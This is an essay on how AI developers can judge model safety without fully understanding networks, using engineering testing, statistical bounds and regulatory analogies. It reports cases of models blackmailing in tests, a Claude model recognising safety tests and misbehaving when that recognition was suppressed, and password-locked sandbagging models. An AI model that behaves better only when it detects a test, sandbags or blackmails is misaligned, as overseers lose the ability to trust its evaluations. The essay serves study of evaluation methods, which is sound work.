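People who study training have an advantage over evolutionary biologists and historians, because they can repeat the process with one ingredient changed. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, could rerun their training without the rewritten answers. When changing one ingredient reliably changes a trait, researchers have good evidence about where the trait came from. They can use the same method to decide what to change next.

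The method is expensive for the largest models, so developers usually experiment on smaller ones. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They later saw improvements in the larger ones but had no systematic evidence of how the effects changed with size.

This kind of experiment also does not reveal the mechanism. It can show that rewritten advice made Claude less likely to blackmail anyone, but not which neurons changed or whether an older tendency is still there but suppressed.

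One way to connect a network's origin with its mechanism is to treat circuits as things that training selects, much as natural selection acts on organisms. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with this analogy but came to think that it takes the hardest part for granted, which is deciding what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment. The analogy's predictions change with those choices. A biologist can usually see where one animal ends and another begins, but gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights together, so a researcher must find a way to say which weights belong to a circuit before explaining how it arose.

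## What can engineers know about a device they cannot explain?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even if they cannot say which weights form a circuit or why training produced it. Engineers have long made such decisions. Masons built cathedral vaults before anyone could calculate the forces in them, and early aircraft designers chose propellers that no theory described accurately.

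### Forty-eight propellers

In 1916, an aircraft designer might know the engine's power and the speed the aeroplane should reach, but not which propeller would suit them. The theories of the time were too inaccurate for design, so William Durand and Everett Lesley, two engineers at Stanford University, set out to measure propeller performance. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, describes their work in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990).

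Durand and Lesley described the shape of a propeller by five quantities. The first was its pitch, roughly the distance it would advance in one turn if it screwed itself through something solid. The others were how the pitch changed along the blade, and the blade's width, outline and cross-section. Three values for the pitch and two for each of the others gave 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. They tested a three-foot model of each in a wind tunnel, varying the air speed and rotation speed, and measured its thrust and the power it absorbed. They tested further sets of models over the following years.

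The results applied to full-size propellers because efficiency depends mainly on the shape and on one ratio:

J = V ÷ (n × D)

In the ratio J = V/(nD), V is the speed of the air, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. A nine-foot propeller that turns 25 times a second at a flying speed of 150 feet a second has a J of 0.67. A three-foot model turning at the same rate has the same J in a wind of 50 feet a second. The two should be equally efficient, and the larger one should give 3⁴ = 81 times the thrust and need 3⁵ = 243 times the power. A designer could use charts of such results to choose a suitable pitch and diameter.

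Durand and Lesley later checked the method by comparing five propellers in flight with models of the same shapes. Their 1926 report is listed in Stanford Libraries' *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*. The efficiencies were close, but thrust and power were 6 to 10 per cent higher in flight than predicted from the models. Designers who know the size and direction of this error can allow for it.

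Designers already had the data they needed when other researchers used the measurements to look for an explanation. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* sought "a clear insight into the mechanism of the propeller action". It found that, under flight conditions, the speed of the air behind the propeller varied linearly with the speed of the blade tips.

Vincenti calls the method parameter variation. It let engineers manage without a good theory of how blades produce thrust, but they still needed some physics to know that J was the ratio to keep the same. Vincenti had used theory himself as an engineer running one of the first large supersonic wind tunnels in the United States from 1946 to 1948, and he says in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* that engineers use theory very differently from scientists. A designer can use a theory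 that gives a wing's lift accurately enough, even if it misdescribes the airflow.

AI developers also use parameter variation to fit scaling laws, and Kutasov and colleagues used it to find training examples that reduce blackmail. But nobody has found a counterpart to J for a model's conduct, a ratio developers could use to determine when a test and a real situation are equivalent.

### Understanding as a skill

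Some philosophers would say that Durand and Lesley's readers did understand propellers. In *Technological Understanding*, De Jong and De Haro (2025) define such understanding as the ability to recognise how to achieve a practical aim with an artefact. They adapt an idea from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. By analogy, someone who understands a device can anticipate roughly what it will do in a given situation. De Jong and De Haro treat this as a cognitive skill, distinct from merely having knowledge.

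They also describe a more specific kind of understanding for designers, who must be able to create an artefact whose physical structure produces a phenomenon that achieves the aim. In one of their examples, the designers of an MRI scanner have to know how magnetic fields act on the body and how to build a machine that uses this effect.

This account explains why people can become good at using chatbots without knowing anything about neurons. It also implies that understanding depends on the aim, so the same developer may understand a network well when the aim is to read postcodes and badly when it is to advise on moral dilemmas. The definition for designers fits less well. Developers produce networks that achieve their aims, but they don't choose the structure that makes this possible. They also don't always anticipate results. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, for example, skipping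 one rewriting step had an unexpectedly large effect.

Understanding in this sense is also not enough for assurance. A driver with twenty years' experience has plenty of this understanding, but she can't certify her car's brakes.

### What 3,000 clean trials are worth

Engineers can put a limit on how often a device fails without knowing how it works. Suppose a device fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

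(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a device completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. For 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such series of trials would be free of failures.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95 per cent confidence) |
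|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 per cent |

If testers see a single failure, they need about 4,740 trials, rather than 3,000, to reach the same bound of 0.1 per cent. Even a bound this low can allow a lot of harm, since a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could fail in up to 1,000 of them. Testers must also be able to recognise a failure, and a subtly dishonest answer is harder to recognise than a broken axle.

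The calculation depends on three assumptions.

**Trials should resemble real use.** In 1928, US government engineers found in a wind tunnel that a new metal cover for aircraft engines greatly reduced drag. NASA's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* raises the possibility that the result would have been different with another aeroplane of the time. AI developers have a similar problem when users give a model longer tasks or more computing power than testers did. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting of nearly 200 people, includes among the field's weaknesses tests run with a fraction of the computing power used in real deployments.

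**The trials are independent.** Testers often produce thousands of prompts by varying a few stories, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials in each group and r is how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 to 1. If 3,000 prompts come from three stories and r is 0.5, they count as about six independent trials. Six independent trials with no failures give an upper bound of 39 per cent on the failure rate.

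A record of clean trials counts only while the device stays the same. Further training makes a model a new device. Rerunning the old tests helps, as characterization tests do for legacy software, but the count of clean trials starts again unless the developer can show what the training left unchanged. An AI agent can also change while its weights stay fixed, because it accumulates notes, files and instructions as it works.

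Driverless taxis come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. Waymo began in clearly marked areas of suburban Phoenix, where the roads formed a grid and the weather was good. According to *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026), its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Deaths are rarer than injuries, so evidence about them takes longer to collect. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

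Testing alone can therefore support a claim about the failures somebody would notice in one version of a device, under conditions like those of the tests. Such a claim is often enough for a postcode reader or a driverless taxi in a fixed area. It is much less useful for a chatbot, whose users can ask for anything and sometimes try to make it fail.

### A sealed box with unknown states

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore studied what anyone can learn about a sealed machine by pressing its buttons and watching its lights. The machines in his paper, *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and the state determines the output. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine behaves differently but would have given the same results in that experiment.

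Suppose a box has one button and one lamp, and the lamp stays off through 1,000 presses. The lamp may never light, which requires only one state, or the box may count presses and light the lamp on the 1,001st. One more press would distinguish these two boxes, but it would not distinguish the first from a box that lights its lamp on the millionth press. No number of presses can rule out a box with enough states to light its lamp later.

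If the experimenters know the maximum number of states and can reset the machine, a finite set of experiments is enough to work out its behaviour. But the number of experiments may be enormous. A lock that opens after six correct digits in a row needs only seven states, but a burglar may have to try a million codes. A twenty-digit lock needs 21 states and has 10²⁰ possible codes.

The lock also shows why a low failure rate may not be reassuring. Random digits will almost never open it, so thousands of random trials would correctly support a very low bound on the failure rate, but someone who knows the code can open it every time. People who search for jailbreaks are more like burglars than random users. The password that restored the sandbagging models' abilities in the auditing game worked much like the lock's code.

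Moore's theorem does not rule out identifying a trained network completely, because anyone who has its file can look inside it. The number of states is also known to be finite, since the file and the computer's memory are finite, but trying every prompt is still impractical. A locksmith can take a lock apart and read the code from its wheels, but researchers who take a network apart can't yet find every condition that would trigger a dangerous behaviour.

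### A test the model recognised

Earlier devices have behaved differently in tests than in ordinary use. In 2015, US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the pattern of an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because the cars would have passed those too.

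Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately. A similar problem arose through training in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The model recognised Anthropic's safety tests as tests and never misbehaved in them, but misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases when researchers suppressed that recognition. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that internal features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. These features were active when the model read the emails in a blackmail test.

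As the researcher Tim Hua describes the suppression, Anthropic's team used features from a sparse autoencoder and pairs of statements that differed only in whether they called a scenario real or fictional. A common way to use such pairs is to calculate

c = (average activations for tests) − (average activations for real situations)

and then subtract some multiple of c from the model's activations as it runs. Suppose, with only two activations, that tests average (3, 1) and real situations average (1, 1). Then c is (2, 0). If the activations during a blackmail test are (3, 2), subtracting c leaves (1, 2). The part associated with tests has changed, and the rest of the situation has not.

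A bound calculated from the original tests could have been badly wrong. If Anthropic had run 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the upper bound would have been 0.1 per cent, one eightieth of the failure rate when recognition was suppressed. Running more of the same tests would have lowered the bound without making it more reliable.

The 8 per cent figure may not be the true rate in real use either, because subtracting numbers from a model's activations could damage the model in ways that cause misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined this possibility in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering along the direction that separated tests from real use affected three tasks, and random directions of matched size reproduced none of the effects. The steering also modestly reduced the model's accuracy on general problems. Steering one way made the model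 less likely to label anything a test, including real tests, and steering the other way made it more likely to label real conversations as tests, so neither made it more accurate at recognising when it was being tested.

Outsiders disagreed about how much of Sonnet 4.5's apparent improvement was real. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception, said it could not rule out that the low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", as Fortune (2025) reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argued that the model's recognition of tests was not the main explanation, since its behaviour also improved on tests that gave it nothing to distinguish them from ordinary use. His argument is strong for ordinary requests but weaker for extreme situations, which are the hardest to stage convincingly.

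For its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing tests. According to the explanation Willison quotes, the model often said it was being tested, the tests were many variants of only three stories, and Anthropic did not trust them to represent real extreme situations. These problems violated two of the three assumptions behind the arithmetic.

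### Using the inside view to check a test

In the Sonnet 4.5 case, which Google DeepMind cited when it changed its aims, examining the model's internals showed that a test was misleading. Such information can also correct estimates of how often a model fails. Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, but a probe indicates that it recognised 2,850 of them as tests. If recognition might change its behaviour, only the other 150 trials are good evidence about real use. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1 to about 2 per cent.

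This correction depends on the probe, which may miss some cases of recognition. The correction may also be too strict, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. Under this correction, almost no test of such a model would count, even though recognising tests has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

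Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes simulations of deployment alongside standard tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to provoke failures. Monitoring is useful because real users create conditions that testers did not think of. But it finds a failure only once the model is in use, which is too late if the first failure could be catastrophic.

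### How aircraft and drugs win approval

Regulators let people use dangerous things without requiring a complete understanding of them. For airliners, they require a catastrophic failure of a system to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually interpret as less than once in a billion flying hours. Testing alone could never show this because, by the arithmetic above, it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aeroplane.

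Engineers get to such low numbers by knowing how an aeroplane fits together. If two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 1 in 10 billion. Testers can measure each system's failure rate, and engineers rely on the design to justify multiplying the two. Investigators also look hard for ways the systems could fail together. In 1989, an engine on a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems.

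Engineers test an aircraft wing at one and a half times the largest load they expect in service. Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke, at 154 per cent of the largest expected load. Physics makes it almost certain that a wing that survives a heavy load will survive a lighter one of the same kind. No such rule applies to language models, and one that handles a difficult moral dilemma well may still handle an easier one badly.

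Drugs are a closer comparison, since doctors used general anaesthetics and lithium for decades without knowing how they worked. Regulators approve a drug mainly on evidence from trials in people. International guidelines suggest giving a drug for a long-term illness to about 1,500 people before approval. If none of them has a certain side effect, the upper bound on its frequency is 1 in 500. Rarer harms often emerge only after approval. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

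In a good drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, because people who know may behave differently. The drug itself acts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. A language model may behave differently when it is being tested, so its developers need to hide the test from it. Regulators also rely on being able to withdraw a drug after the first harmful cases. A developer could withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it might not be able to reverse the damage if a model attacked computer systems or copied itself beyond the company's control.

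### "Low risk", for the wrong reason

AI companies have begun to make written arguments for safety that combine several kinds of evidence, as aircraft makers do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that conflict with what their developers intended. One of its claims is that severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Four kinds of evidence support this:

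- experience with earlier models
- experiments in which people deliberately tried to produce misaligned models by training
- an analysis of how Anthropic trained the models in question
- direct tests of those models

Anthropic judges that most of these lines of evidence, taken alone, make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't share a weakness, just as two hydraulic systems are safer than one only if the same accident can't disable both. Models' recognition of tests could be a shared weakness, because it might have made both earlier and current models look safer. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

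METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also suspected that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the published evidence.

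Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. It has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose is for outside evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Evaluators can use such access to learn whether monitoring works and whether reported tests are typical, but it does not give them a method for reading a model's aims from its weights.

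In an earlier review, in March, METR (2026) judged that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It would have been less confident if people had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks of use met the first assumption better than any staged test could, but they were poor evidence of what the model would do with a rare opportunity that had not yet come up.

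An argument from limited ability is sound while the limits hold. Engineers argue this way when they say a motor is too weak to break the machine it drives, but they can measure the motor's strength. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risks from the July models to be low, but added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities models need for such research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

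If a model's abilities no longer limit what it might do, developers will need direct evidence of what it is disposed to do. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.
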